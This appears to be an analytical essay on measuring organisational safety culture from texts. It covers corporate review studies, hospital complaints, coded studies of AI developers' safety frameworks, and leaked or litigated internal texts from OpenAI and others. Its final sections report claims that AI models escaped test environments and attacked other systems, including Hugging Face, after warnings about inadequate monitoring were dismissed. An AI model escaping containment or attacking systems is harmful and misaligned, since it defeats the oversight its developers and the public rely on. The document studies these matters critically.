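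Even a good indicator can be hard to interpret. Moniz analysed 417,645 Glassdoor posts about 2,237 American companies and found that language about goals was associated with higher future earnings. Popadak, using 1.8 million reviews, found that language about results was associated with short-term gains but lower long-term company value. Frequent mentions of targets could therefore be a good or a bad sign. Employees also mention ethics both to praise their company and to accuse it of fraud. Reader and colleagues suggest comparing the "pros" and "cons" sections of reviews, which would help distinguish the praise from the accusations.

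### Indicators that group by source

Most of these studies used one source at a time, but Reader and Gillespie (2022) combined seven in *Developing a battery of measures for unobtrusive indicators of organisational culture*. They calculated 83 indicators for 312 large European companies, using 2017 data. Some were counts of words in annual reports, calls with investors and employees' reviews. Others came from patents, the make-up of boards or Google searches, such as how often people searched for a company's name with the word "strike". They assigned each indicator to one of eight dimensions, including integrity, governance and customer focus, then scaled the indicators from 0 to 1 and averaged them within each dimension.

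They then looked for groups of indicators that rose and fell together across the companies. If integrity pervades a company's culture, its employees should praise its honesty in reviews, and its executives should score well on integrity when they speak to investors. The integrity indicators would then form a group, whatever their source.

Most of the groups instead matched the indicators' sources, with Glassdoor indicators grouped together and Google indicators grouped together. The researchers also could not reduce the data to a few dimensions. Even 17 groups accounted for only 63 per cent of the variation between companies, below the researchers' threshold of 75 per cent. Integrity, employee focus and results focus came closest to forming groups of their own, but they think this was probably because each relied on only a few sources.

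The authors attribute this to each source reflecting the values and experiences of a different group. If so, an executive's letter to shareholders is evidence about the culture of executives, or about what they want shareholders to believe, while reviews are evidence about the culture of employees. A company's average score across the two might describe neither group.

The results may instead reflect the type of text. Executives on calls with investors use many figures and hedges whatever their values, and anonymous reviewers tend to be blunt. The study can't separate the two explanations, because each group had its own kind of text. The same problem affects the finding by Li and colleagues that managers and employees give different reasons for changes in culture.

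Internal texts could help show whether differences between managers' and engineers' writing come from the group or the type of text, since both groups at an AI company often write in the same chat channels and managers also write memos. If managers' chat messages resemble their memos more than they resemble engineers' chat messages, the groups probably do differ. If all the chat messages resemble each other, the type of text probably explains more of the differences. In either case, an assessor should report each group and each type of text separately before calculating an overall score.

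### Close reading of chief executives

Word counts also can't show how a speaker uses the words. In *CEO speeches and safety culture*, Russell Craig and Joel Amernic (2017) instead read a small set of texts closely. They examined 19 speeches that Tony Hayward, then chief executive of the oil company BP, gave before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. He gave one of them at BP's annual general meeting on 15 April 2010, five days before the explosion. Craig and Amernic found that his language supported an ideology of economic efficiency and cost control, and that this was inconsistent with an enduring safety culture.

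Their later article, *Using “CEO-speak” to prioritize a safety culture* (Craig and Amernic, 2023), draws on such readings to advise chief executives to use the word "safety", avoid platitudes about it, show genuine commitment, cite meaningful measures of safety performance and not ignore operating risks. A coder could use these five points as a short codebook for executives' statements. Recognising platitudes takes a careful reader, though a program can check for the word "safety". But speechwriters could also follow the advice to make statements score well, and Reader and colleagues want indicators that are hard to manipulate.

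The BP study has two larger weaknesses. Craig and Amernic knew about the explosion when they read the speeches, so hindsight may have influenced what they noticed. They also had no comparison group. Chief executives usually talk about costs when they address shareholders, and Hayward may have done so no more than the heads of other oil companies. A researcher could test this by asking readers to rate anonymised speeches from several companies' annual meetings that spring. In *Guidelines for CEO‐speak*, Amernic and Craig acknowledge that small samples can seem a weakness, but argue that detailed cases can change how people think about a subject. That is a good reason to use close reading to find patterns worth testing, but a poor basis for concluding that BP's language was unusual.

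### Do the measures predict harm?

The battery of 83 indicators has so far shown only weak links with any outcome. The strongest correlation, 0.19, was between customer focus and companies' return on capital in the following year, which accounts for less than 4 per cent of the differences in return between companies. The overall score across all the indicators did not meaningfully improve on a prediction from a company's size and sector. The study did not test the battery against accidents or scandals, and it recommends that others do so.

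Haga, Huhtamäki and colleagues tested a text measure against safety records. They added up the scores for five values that Li and colleagues had calculated from executives' answers to investors. Their main analysis covered 16,242 US company-years from 2002 to 2018. Companies with higher scores were less likely to be penalised for violations involving safety or the treatment of employees, and they paid lower fines. They also had lower rates of injury and illness and spent more on safety.

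The injury data are valuable because low fines might only mean that a company was good at avoiding inspectors. But safety isn't one of the five values, so the study cannot show that talk about safety predicts fewer injuries. A well-run company may give confident answers about innovation and also have fewer injuries because it maintains its machinery. The researchers tried to account for such explanations, for example by matching similar companies, but matching only covers differences they measured. Injury rates are also a poor measure for AI developers, whose safety problems mostly involve harm to people outside the company. Very few of their engineers are injured at work, so a low injury rate would reveal almost nothing about whether they test their models properly.

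Hospitals are a better parallel because their mistakes harm the people they serve. Reader and Gillespie (2020), in *Stakeholders in safety*, asked 137 English hospital trusts for 50 anonymised complaints each and received 2,017 usable ones from 59 trusts. Two trained coders identified the problems in every complaint, grading clinical problems from 1 to 3 for severity and non-clinical problems, such as car parking, as 0. Each trust's score was the average of these grades.

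The researchers compared these scores with the ratio of actual to expected deaths at each trust. Complaint severity explained some variation in this ratio that staff surveys and 242,859 staff incident reports did not. According to a talk on the research, *Healthcare Complaints as an Indicator of Hospital Safety Performance*, staff incident reports had no relationship with mortality, perhaps because their number also depends on how willing staff are to report.

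According to the talk, the share of complaints that described major or catastrophic harm ranged from 0 to 48 per cent across hospitals. With about 34 complaints per hospital and an overall share of 17 per cent, chance alone would put most hospitals between about 4 and 29 per cent. A figure of 48 per cent is well outside that range, but small differences between hospitals mean very little.

A more basic problem is that complaints often follow harm. If a patient dies after a mistake, the family may complain, so the severity score may partly record the deaths it is supposed to explain. Complaints also describe what staff did, and a hospital's culture is only one possible reason for their behaviour.

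Gillespie and Reader later automated the approach in *Online patient feedback as a safety valve* (2022), using a program to identify likely safety incidents in comments that patients and families in England had posted online. The program's results were associated with hospital mortality and independent of staff-reported incidents. Patients often described incidents that staff had missed or left unresolved. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be reports from users and outside researchers. An assessor could code these and check whether the same faults appear in the company's own tickets.

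*Tone at the Bottom* reports that the text of employees' reviews on Glassdoor can be used to measure the risk of corporate misconduct. *Uncovering organisational pride and psychological safety from glassdoor reviews* (2025) uses the same source to study psychological safety, which is roughly people's confidence that they can speak up without being punished for it. Psychological safety is much closer to the nuclear traits than a count of words about results is. However, people with a grievance may be more likely to post a review, and companies can encourage favourable ones.

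The evidence that text measures predict safety outcomes is therefore weak. The hospital results are the most encouraging, but they are based on text from patients. None of these studies used the messages that staff send each other about a hazard, which are the texts that matter most here.

### High or low compared with what?

Even an indicator with no proven link to accidents is easier to interpret when an assessor has the same figure for other organisations. An early tool by Reader and Gillespie had 60 indicators, and a company's score was the number of positive ones minus the number of negative ones. They tried it on ten companies. The two best each scored 23, the worst scored −28, and the average was 7.3. A score of 7 is therefore about average for this group, although by itself it might seem healthy because positive indicators outnumber negative ones.

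Some indicators had a built-in comparison. Research spending, for example, counted as positive only if it was above the average for the company's competitors over three years. Other indicators, such as whether a caller to the customer service line could reach a human being, involved no comparison. Coders' agreement averaged 0.65, which the paper describes as highly reliable, but it is too low for a difference of two or three points between companies to mean much.

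The choice of companies also affects the result. Seven of the ten were high performers, so a score of 7 might have been above average in a more ordinary group. The texts must also be of the same kind, since a company that supplied chat messages would probably look more careless than one that supplied only board minutes.

A developer can rank well against others and still have a poor safety culture. Suppose an assessor obtained comparable messages from five AI developers, which no outsider has yet done, and found that they answered 10, 12, 15, 18 and 30 per cent of their engineers' safety objections. The fifth company would rank first by a wide margin but still leave 70 per cent of the objections unanswered. An assessor therefore also needs to set a minimum standard before anyone sees the scores.

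## Coded studies of AI developers' published texts

AI developers' blog posts, research papers and safety frameworks are public, so researchers can code them without a court order or a leak. The existing studies use very different methods. One team counted words in ten years of OpenAI's output, another closely read documents from three companies to identify what their language makes seem legitimate, and a third scored twelve companies' frameworks against a checklist. None was designed to measure safety culture as a whole, but all provide evidence of what the companies say they prioritise.

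### Ten years of OpenAI's vocabulary

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examines how OpenAI has used "ethics", "safety", "alignment" (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and related words in public. The corpus contains 454 documents from December 2015 to July 2025, including 424 articles from the News and Research sections of the company's website. The other 30 are research publications that the team selected, from the 180 it checked, because they used "ethics" or a variant of it. Measuring how rare the word is in OpenAI's research therefore requires looking at all 180.

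The researchers grouped related words into a library of 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safety" and "safely" counted as one, and used a program to count each concept by year. They also used a program to cluster common phrases by meaning, to find themes they had not listed in advance. They manually audited the texts that used "ethics" or carried a safety tag, recording where the word appeared and how the writer used it. At least two researchers discussed each ambiguous case, but the team gave no figure for intercoder agreement.

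These are some of the counts for the website articles:

| Concept | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 16 | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| risk | 0 | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| policy | 143 | 27 | 20 | 92 | 122 | 57 |
| alignment | 0 | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| ethics | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

"Safe" and its variants reached 687 mentions in 2024, compared with 7 for "ethics". Only 16 of the 424 articles used "ethics", and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced a new chief compliance officer whose old job title at Uber included the word. Of the 52 research articles that OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety", only 7 used the word in the body text.

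The table shows raw counts, which rise when a company publishes more. Comparing two words within the same year avoids this problem. In 2022, "alignment" was almost as common as "safe", and by 2024 it was about a seventeenth as common. But the drop could reflect relabelling more than a loss of interest. OpenAI once tagged its article "Planning for AGI and beyond" as "Safety & Alignment" and now tags it only as "Safety".

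The same word can also mean different things. The 143 mentions of "policy" in 2017 have little to do with governance, because in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, a policy is the program's rule for choosing actions. The team noticed this by looking at the phrases around the word. Part of the 2019 jump in "safe" probably comes from the name of Safety Gym, a set of test environments OpenAI released that year.

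Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a language of safety and alignment. In their view, this won over engineers, investors and partners, but it marginalised questions of justice and favoured staff who work on technical risk and compliance. The counts fit the claim that OpenAI's public vocabulary is narrow, but they are weaker support for the charge of "ethics-washing", which means using ethics to improve a company's reputation without letting it constrain what the company does. A company using ethics this way would presumably mention it more than seven times a year. The researchers could reply that OpenAI now uses "safety" for the same purpose, but to show that, they would need to know what the company decided while it was writing about safety. They also say that the framing significantly affects design and priorities inside the company, but their corpus contains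 no internal texts.

Such counts do not show a company's priorities, because prioritising something means choosing it over something else, and a word count does not record what the company gave up. The count for "safe" peaked in 2024, the year in which Jan Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat at OpenAI. The peak is not evidence for or against his claim, since a company has more to write about when it is doing more safety work and more reason to write when it is under criticism. One specific sentence can be more informative about priorities than hundreds of mentions. For example, OpenAI wrote that it had spent over six months making GPT-4 safer before release, which at least states how much time the company gave up and is specific enough for somebody to check.

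The study's most useful result for other coders may be that 17.2 per cent of the 180 OpenAI publications used "ethics" or a variant, compared with 3.8 per cent of the website articles. Two of the three publications that used these words most had co-authors from outside OpenAI. Vocabulary therefore depends on the audience and the co-authors even within one company, which is another reason to compare developers only on texts of the same kind.

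### Who answers for harm

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examine whom companies hold responsible when something goes wrong, which word counts also can't show. They use critical discourse analysis, a method that examines how language makes some arrangements of power seem normal or legitimate. They searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and drew their documents from the top 25 results for each company. The final 75 documents comprise 38 updates on matters such as new policies and committees, 28 opinion pieces, and 9 help or research pages. They used Google's search engine, so one of the three companies determined the ranking. This matters little for a close reading, but it would matter if the same sample were used to count words.

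The first author read a random subset and drafted codes for what the documents discuss, such as "Enforcement Limitations". Two authors then tested the codes on more documents and revised them over several rounds before the first author coded the full set. Other codes covered rhetorical strategies, such as "Cautious Innovation" and "Metaphors". The team then compared patterns across the documents and looked for omissions and alternative readings. Because one person did the final coding, there is no measure of agreement between coders for the full set.

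The researchers found that the companies write freely about responsibility for preventing future harm and assign it to many parties. Google describes developers as the front line against bad actors, but also asks governments and civil society for guidance and expects users not to trust a system more than it deserves. The companies are vague about accountability, the obligation to explain and justify harm that a model has caused, and rarely make clear who would face consequences. In one document, Google advises governments to be cautious about changing liability rules for AI, because the wrong rules might stifle innovation or even reduce safety.

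The companies describe their own governance committees and policies at length and welcome outside rules, but with conditions. Anthropic, for instance, wants regulation to be "as surgical as possible". The documents list risks from biased answers to bioweapons and present safety as a continuous cycle of testing, release, monitoring and correction. OpenAI writes that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and gives this as a reason to release systems gradually and learn from how people use them.

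An assessor using the nuclear traits might score that sentence as a questioning attitude, since OpenAI admits what it does not know. De and colleagues think such passages leave room for failure, because it is hard to blame a company for missing a danger it had already called unpredictable. INPO's "Conservative Bias" suggests the stronger objection that, if laboratory tests cannot establish that a system is safe, the company is doing the rest of its testing on the public.

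The same disagreement arises over committees. In the framework study, OpenAI scored 90 per cent for board oversight, because its framework gives a Safety and Security Committee the power to review decisions and lets the board reverse them. De and colleagues cite the committee's announcement as an example of a company constructing authority by listing eminent members and advisers. These judgements are compatible, because a committee can have real power and also be good publicity. But the discourse analysis draws attention to the committee's membership, which originally included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A reader who relied on the score alone might not ask how well a committee can check a chief executive who sits on it.

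The companies also compare AI with older dangerous technologies. Anthropic points out that nuclear power stations have continuous radiation monitoring and regular site inspections. De and colleagues think these comparisons make the companies look like natural stewards of a dangerous technology. Critics can also use the comparisons to hold the companies to a demanding standard, because nuclear inspectors work for an outside body that can close the plant.

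A weakness of this method is that it is hard to say what a company could write that would count against the interpretation. The researchers describe the companies' calls for regulation as selective and suspect that the participation they offer outsiders is symbolic. It may well be, but that depends on what the companies did with the advice they received, which published documents seldom show. The finding on accountability is stronger because a reader could refute it by finding passages in which a company accepts specific consequences for harm. De and colleagues have published their documents and codebook, so readers can check for such passages.

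### Scoring the safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, assesses each company's framework against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework explains how a company will manage catastrophic risks. Three criteria concern culture: a strong "tone from the top", a strong risk culture and a strong speak-up culture. These resemble some indicators in the EU's Code of Practice.

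A company can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on each criterion. It gets 0 if its framework does not mention the subject, 10 for a bare acknowledgement, 50 for "decent information" with important gaps, and 75 for substantial detail with minor gaps. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, which include culture, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. The team gives quotations and reasons for every score.

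The three culture scores have equal weight and together make up 10 per cent of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total. Each therefore accounts for less than one percentage point of a company's overall result, so a company could forbid its staff to raise concerns and still keep almost the same ranking.

| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speak-up culture | Culture overall |
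|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50 | 50 | 90 | 63 |
| xAI | 50 | 50 | 75 | 58 |
| G42 | 50 | 0 | 90 | 47 |
| NVIDIA | 25 | 75 | 10 | 37 |
| Microsoft | 10 | 10 | 75 | 32 |
| OpenAI | 25 | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| Amazon | 50 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Google DeepMind | 10 | 25 | 0 | 12 |
| Meta | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The other three companies (Magic, Naver and Cohere) scored between 7 and 12 per cent for culture overall.

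The scores for tone depend heavily on phrasing. xAI scored 50 per cent, partly for stating that it "seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models". Meta scored 10 per cent after writing about releasing models responsibly without describing specific risks or how it would manage them. A communications department could quickly close that gap by rewriting the text.

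NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used for AI, got the highest score for risk culture, 75 per cent. Its framework mentions "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work of engineers, researchers and product managers". The researchers also credited it with interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs and holding regular safety drills. The interviews and drills are more concrete than the general statement, but the passages don't show how often the drills take place, what staff do in them, or whether an engineer's warning has ever delayed a product. None of the passages addresses a conflict between safety and another goal, which is where the NRC expects safety culture to show.

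The 75 per cent therefore measures how fully NVIDIA's framework describes practices that people associate with a good risk culture, and is a poor measure of the culture itself. The description still has some value because a company that writes about drills has at least thought of them, and if none take place, its staff can ask why. The sentences about interviews also contributed to NVIDIA's score of 50 for having people who can challenge management, and those about drills contributed to its 75 for escalation procedures, so the same few sentences raised three scores.

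Other scores on this criterion are hard to reconcile. Anthropic got 50 per cent for compulsory security training, and xAI got the same for saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. A rule that marks down discretionary language should presumably have given xAI the lower score.

The criterion on speaking up is the most useful of the three because it rewards commitments that are specific enough to break. Anthropic's framework promised that:

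- staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the executive in charge of it;
- the company would protect them from retaliation;
- reports about that executive could go to the board;
- no contract would stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns.

OpenAI's framework mentioned a whistleblower policy without a commitment against retaliation, and scored 25. Anthropic's reporting channel only covers breaches of the policy, so an engineer who thinks the company is fully following the policy but the policy is too weak cannot use the channel to raise that concern.

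The scores for G42 and Anthropic need careful reading. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that shares the top score for speaking up. The researchers disclose this, but the quoted passages are still worth checking. Anthropic's scores refer to the May 2025 version of its framework, which the company replaced in February 2026.

The researchers acknowledge the main limitation, which is that they assess only whether a commitment is present, not whether it is good or whether the company keeps it. They also calculate what a company would score if it adopted the best provision from any rival on every criterion. For culture, that score is 72 per cent, higher than any company's actual score. They take such figures as a sign that higher scores are achievable. But a company could reach 72 per cent by copying a page of text, and this might not change anything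 for its staff.

### Grades from a panel

A second scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), uses more kinds of evidence to grade nine companies. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers based the grades largely on the companies' public policies, research and disclosures and on press reports, supplemented by a survey of the companies.

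In the July 2026 edition, the grade for governance and accountability combines four indicators. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-, while Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got Fs. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey. They may govern themselves badly, or the reviewers may have had less information about them, and readers cannot tell which from the grades alone.

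Anthropic leads on both scorecards. xAI came second for culture when researchers read only its framework, where a few sentences were enough to earn that score, but it failed on governance when a panel considered other evidence. These results do not contradict each other, because the assessments cover different subjects and were at least about six months apart.

An earlier edition of the index also pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral lacked public whistleblowing policies, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. SaferAI scored Anthropic and xAI, among other companies, highly for their commitments to people who speak up. A framework can promise protection while the policy that sets out who qualifies, and for what, stays private. The post argues that internal channels need to be reliable because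 people try them first. Three-quarters of those who received awards from the American financial regulator's whistleblower programme had first raised their concerns internally.

### Omissions and broken promises

Published texts can support findings about omissions as well as espoused priorities, but findings about omissions are stronger when the coders have read more of a company's output. Wilfley and colleagues collected every article they could find in two sections of OpenAI's website, so their claim that "ethics" is rare there is secure. De and colleagues read a few dozen documents per company, so they could have missed a passage on accountability in another document. SaferAI's researchers read one document per company. They gave Meta and Google DeepMind 0 for speaking up because the companies' frameworks do not cover it, but either company could have a good policy elsewhere.

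An omission shared by all the companies is more informative than one company's omission, since a single company's drafting style can't explain it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve companies 0 on whether they promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. But coders find only the omissions that their criteria prompt them to look for.

Although these texts show little of how people behave, they are worth coding partly because they can be compared. Twelve companies published frameworks after making the same commitment at a summit in Seoul in 2024, so a coder can put their passages on the same subject side by side.

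Another reason is that outsiders can check public promises. In the February draft of its framework, xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The draft also set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded them on cyber tests, and the final version, published in August, omitted them. The final version also said that xAI "may" notify law enforcement in cases where the draft had committed to doing so immediately.

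This sequence, drawn entirely from public material, is close to evidence of enacted priorities. It shows that xAI loosened its stated limits around the time a product exceeded them, but not why. xAI's staff may have concluded that the thresholds were badly designed. SaferAI's researchers note that without a published list of changes and reasons, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has learned something or retreated from its commitments. Anthropic published its reasons when it dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally, so readers can judge them.

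Other developers have such gaps too. Cumming (2025) announced the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's index under the title *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Breaking a promise may also become expensive, because a Californian law, SB-53, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. Lawyers will probably make the promises vaguer in response. If the next round of frameworks contains more "may" and less "will", coders should therefore consider whether the companies care less about safety or have only become more careful about what they promise.

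A coder could record each promise with its date, its exact wording and the evidence that would show whether the company kept it. The coder could check Anthropic's commitment on contracts against the agreements that departing employees sign, and any of those employees could provide a copy. Checking the commitment on its anonymous reporting channel would require the reports, the replies and evidence of what changed afterwards, all of which are inside the company.

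## Internal texts of AI developers that have become public

Some internal reports, replies and decisions of AI developers have become public through a lawsuit, journalists, watchdog groups and staff. In most cases someone chose the texts to prove a point about a person or company, and had no reason to include anything that weakened that point. Most of the texts come from one company, OpenAI. Before coding any of them, an assessor has to ask who chose them and what the rest of the file might contain.

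### Exhibits from a lawsuit

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI. He sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, accusing them of betraying a shared plan to keep the organisation a nonprofit. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) describes three weeks of hearings with hundreds of pieces of evidence, including emails, diary entries and text messages. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict. Because the verdict rested on timing, it doesn't settle which side interpreted the texts correctly.

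The lawsuit opened files that nobody would have volunteered, such as Brockman's private journal, which Musk's lawyers got through discovery, the procedure that makes each side hand over relevant documents. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI complained that Musk had "cherry-picked" snippets from the journal, and it compared his filing with a longer excerpt of remarks he had made in 2017. The filing presented Musk as wanting OpenAI to remain "essentially philanthropic", while the longer excerpt showed him discussing a change from a nonprofit to a "B-corp" or "C-corp". The extra lines could change how a coder classifies the passage, but OpenAI also chose where its excerpt began and ended.

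Opposing lawyers correct each other's selection of documents only on the points they dispute, which here were money, control and promises to a donor. Neither side therefore had much reason to show the jury routine safety reviews. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had also made clear that she didn't want a debate about the dangers of AI. The best-known exhibit, quoted in Fortune (2026), comes from Altman's brief removal as chief executive in 2023. He asked Mira Murati, a company officer, whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." The exchange is unguarded, but it is about Altman's job, so it would get no safety code.

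Some of the most relevant evidence on safety was Mira Murati's recollection of a conversation. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she told lawyers that Sam Altman had assured her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the internal board that reviews models before release. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. Her statement was sworn, but a coder would still want the lawyers' advice, any message in which Altman described it, and the review board's records, which would show whether the model skipped the review.

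The rules of evidence removed other material. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) excluded posts from 17 May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive gave his reasons for leaving. The order doesn't name him, but the description fits Jan Leike. The judge ruled that the posts were hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered as proof of what they assert. She also excluded documents about a law firm's investigation into Altman's removal, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's opinion that unaddressed AI risks could become catastrophic. She allowed his opinions on the risks more generally and on companies' incentives to take them. These rulings may have been right for a trial, but a study of culture can still use the posts as evidence of what a departing leader believed. A coder also can't infer from a subject's absence from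 the exhibits that nobody at OpenAI wrote about it.

The exhibits are public records, and editors have transcribed many of them into a dataset that anyone can download. The dataset would be a convenient place to start a coding study, but much of the material is irrelevant, including a 282-page compendium of a charity's rules for donors. The editors also added headlines and comments, which coders should remove before they read the texts.

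### Memos and private notes

In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026) quotes Farrow as saying that they drew on undisclosed internal memos, more than 200 pages of other documents and interviews with more than 100 people. Ilya Sutskever compiled the memos while he was OpenAI's chief scientist. The other main source was a set of notes that Dario Amodei took while he worked on safety at OpenAI, before he co-founded Anthropic.

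Tech Brew reports that one of Sutskever's memos opens by listing what Altman shows "a consistent pattern of", starting with "Lying", and that Amodei wrote, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." Some board members took the documents as proof that they could not trust Altman, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

Sutskever was assembling a case, and the reporters then chose from what he had assembled, so the published material is selective even if internal memos seem more candid than a company's blog. Sutskever and Amodei both now run competitors of OpenAI. That rivalry can't have influenced what Amodei wrote before Anthropic existed, though his quarrel with Altman could have. A memo about one man's honesty is mainly evidence about that man, but it is also evidence about the organisation's culture if other documents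 show that staff came to expect deception and worked around it.

The passages about particular decisions are more useful to a coder. Amodei wanted OpenAI's charter to require it to stop competing with any rival that came closer to building artificial general intelligence safely, and to help that rival instead. This was his chief safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. According to his notes, he found out as the deal closed that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger. A coder with access to the contract could check this and compare the priority espoused in the charter with the one enacted in the contract.

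The New Yorker also reported that the superalignment team got about 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware, although the company had pledged 20 per cent. If both figures refer to the same total over the same period, the team received between a twentieth and a tenth of what it was promised. This is stronger evidence for Leike's complaint than his own post, but confirming it would require the allocation records.

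According to Tech Brew, the independent investigation into the allegations against Altman produced no written report, so outsiders can't see how the investigators weighed the memos against other evidence.

### A file of complaints

Two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files* in June 2025. According to Nolan's *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (2025), the groups drew on legal complaints, social media posts, press reports and open letters, and much of the information was already public. OpenAI did not respond to her request for comment.

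The groups set out to collect "documented concerns", so the collection understandably includes few satisfied employees. It is a good index of allegations but can't be used to estimate how often things went well. The bigger danger is counting the same event more than once. Leike's criticism appeared in his posts, in the press, and apparently among the exhibits that Musk's lawyers hoped to use. A coder who treated each appearance as a separate document would count his criticism three times, so coders should count events and list the related documents under each one.

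### Staff messages, at Anthropic and elsewhere

When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and warned publicly about the dangers of AI, his colleagues discussed it in a group chat. Isaac and Conger quote two messages from the chat, which The New York Times had viewed, in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*. One employee wrote, "It’s what we’ve all been saying," and added, "It’s just public-facing now." Another wrote approvingly that Coxon had taken "the group chat public."

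A coder could count these messages in Anthropic's favour, because staff were evidently comfortable discussing grave risks. The coder could also count them against the company if staff had been saying the same thing for months and it had carried on regardless. To decide between these readings, the coder would need to know whether anyone with authority read the chat and what they did about it. Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development that Saturday, but nothing in the two messages connects it to the chat. "We've all" is one person's estimate of what colleagues think, and a group chat about AI risk may attract the most worried employees.

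There is much less to quote from other developers. The Irish Times carried a longer version of the story, which draws on a dozen employees and describes researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Google discussing Coxon's posts in office channels, encrypted chats and private dinners, but it quotes none of their messages. In the Musk case, the judge admitted testimony and exhibits about xAI, mainly because they concerned its corporate structure and its competition with OpenAI. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that Musk also failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial. But Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* noted during his testimony that nobody had yet mentioned the racist posts and sexual images that xAI's chatbot Grok had produced. Those outputs are public and would not show how xAI's staff discussed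 them.

Earlier lawsuits and leaks have exposed many internal texts from Google and Meta, mostly about search, advertising and social media. A fair comparison would need the two companies' messages about testing and releasing AI models.

More of OpenAI's internal texts have become public than any other developer's, partly because a wealthy co-founder sued it and several of its leaders left after quarrels. Neither fact shows that its staff handle warnings worse than staff elsewhere. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked other systems, according to a New York Times report that DT Next republished in September 2026. However, the report says OpenAI had the largest known number of incidents.

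Nobody appears to have published a systematic coding of any of these collections. Journalists and watchdogs have picked out themes, but readers can't check those themes as they could check a codebook and a second coder's results.

### Coding the emails about monitoring

The exchange at the start of the New York Times report is a good test of how much a coder could infer about safety culture from internal texts. Two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. Months after the emails, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

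Under the sample codebook entry for dismissed concerns, the coding would look like this:

| Step | Code the report supports | What the full record would add |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Raised: two people state that a check on the models is inadequate | Dates, the models and tests involved, and what the employees asked for |
| Response | Dismissed, provisionally: the only reported reason is the schedule | The executives' own words, and notes of any call or meeting |
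| Outcome | No change, according to the employees | Tickets, and the monitoring settings before and after the emails |
| Link to the later attack | None yet | Technical evidence that the monitoring they wanted would have caught it |

The concern is the best-supported step because the reporters viewed the employees' messages expressing it. The report only paraphrases the executives' reply, and its account of the outcome relies on two people who felt that their warning had no effect. They may be right, but a coder should record the source of each step separately instead of assigning one level of confidence to the whole exchange.

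The article's opening says that executives "ignored" the employees, but the executives had read the concern and replied with a reason for going ahead. A hasty coder might choose "unanswered", which would hide the fact that they knew about the concern, since an email may go unanswered only because the recipient's inbox is full.

If an executive added one sentence to the thread saying that an automatic monitor already covered those tests, the right code would change to "answered with reasons", even if the monitor turned out to be useless. The executives might instead have explained this in a meeting and sent a short email afterwards.

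The executives reportedly gave the release date as their reason for not delaying the tests. Unless the thread contains a better reason, the natural reading is that they put the schedule first. Their reply also falls short of INPO's standard of "Conservative Bias", since they apparently asked for no evidence that the tests were safe to run with the existing monitoring. A more charitable reading is that a delay would have postponed the discovery of dangers, since the tests were partly meant to find out how capable the models were and to secure them, but this is not the reason the executives reportedly gave.

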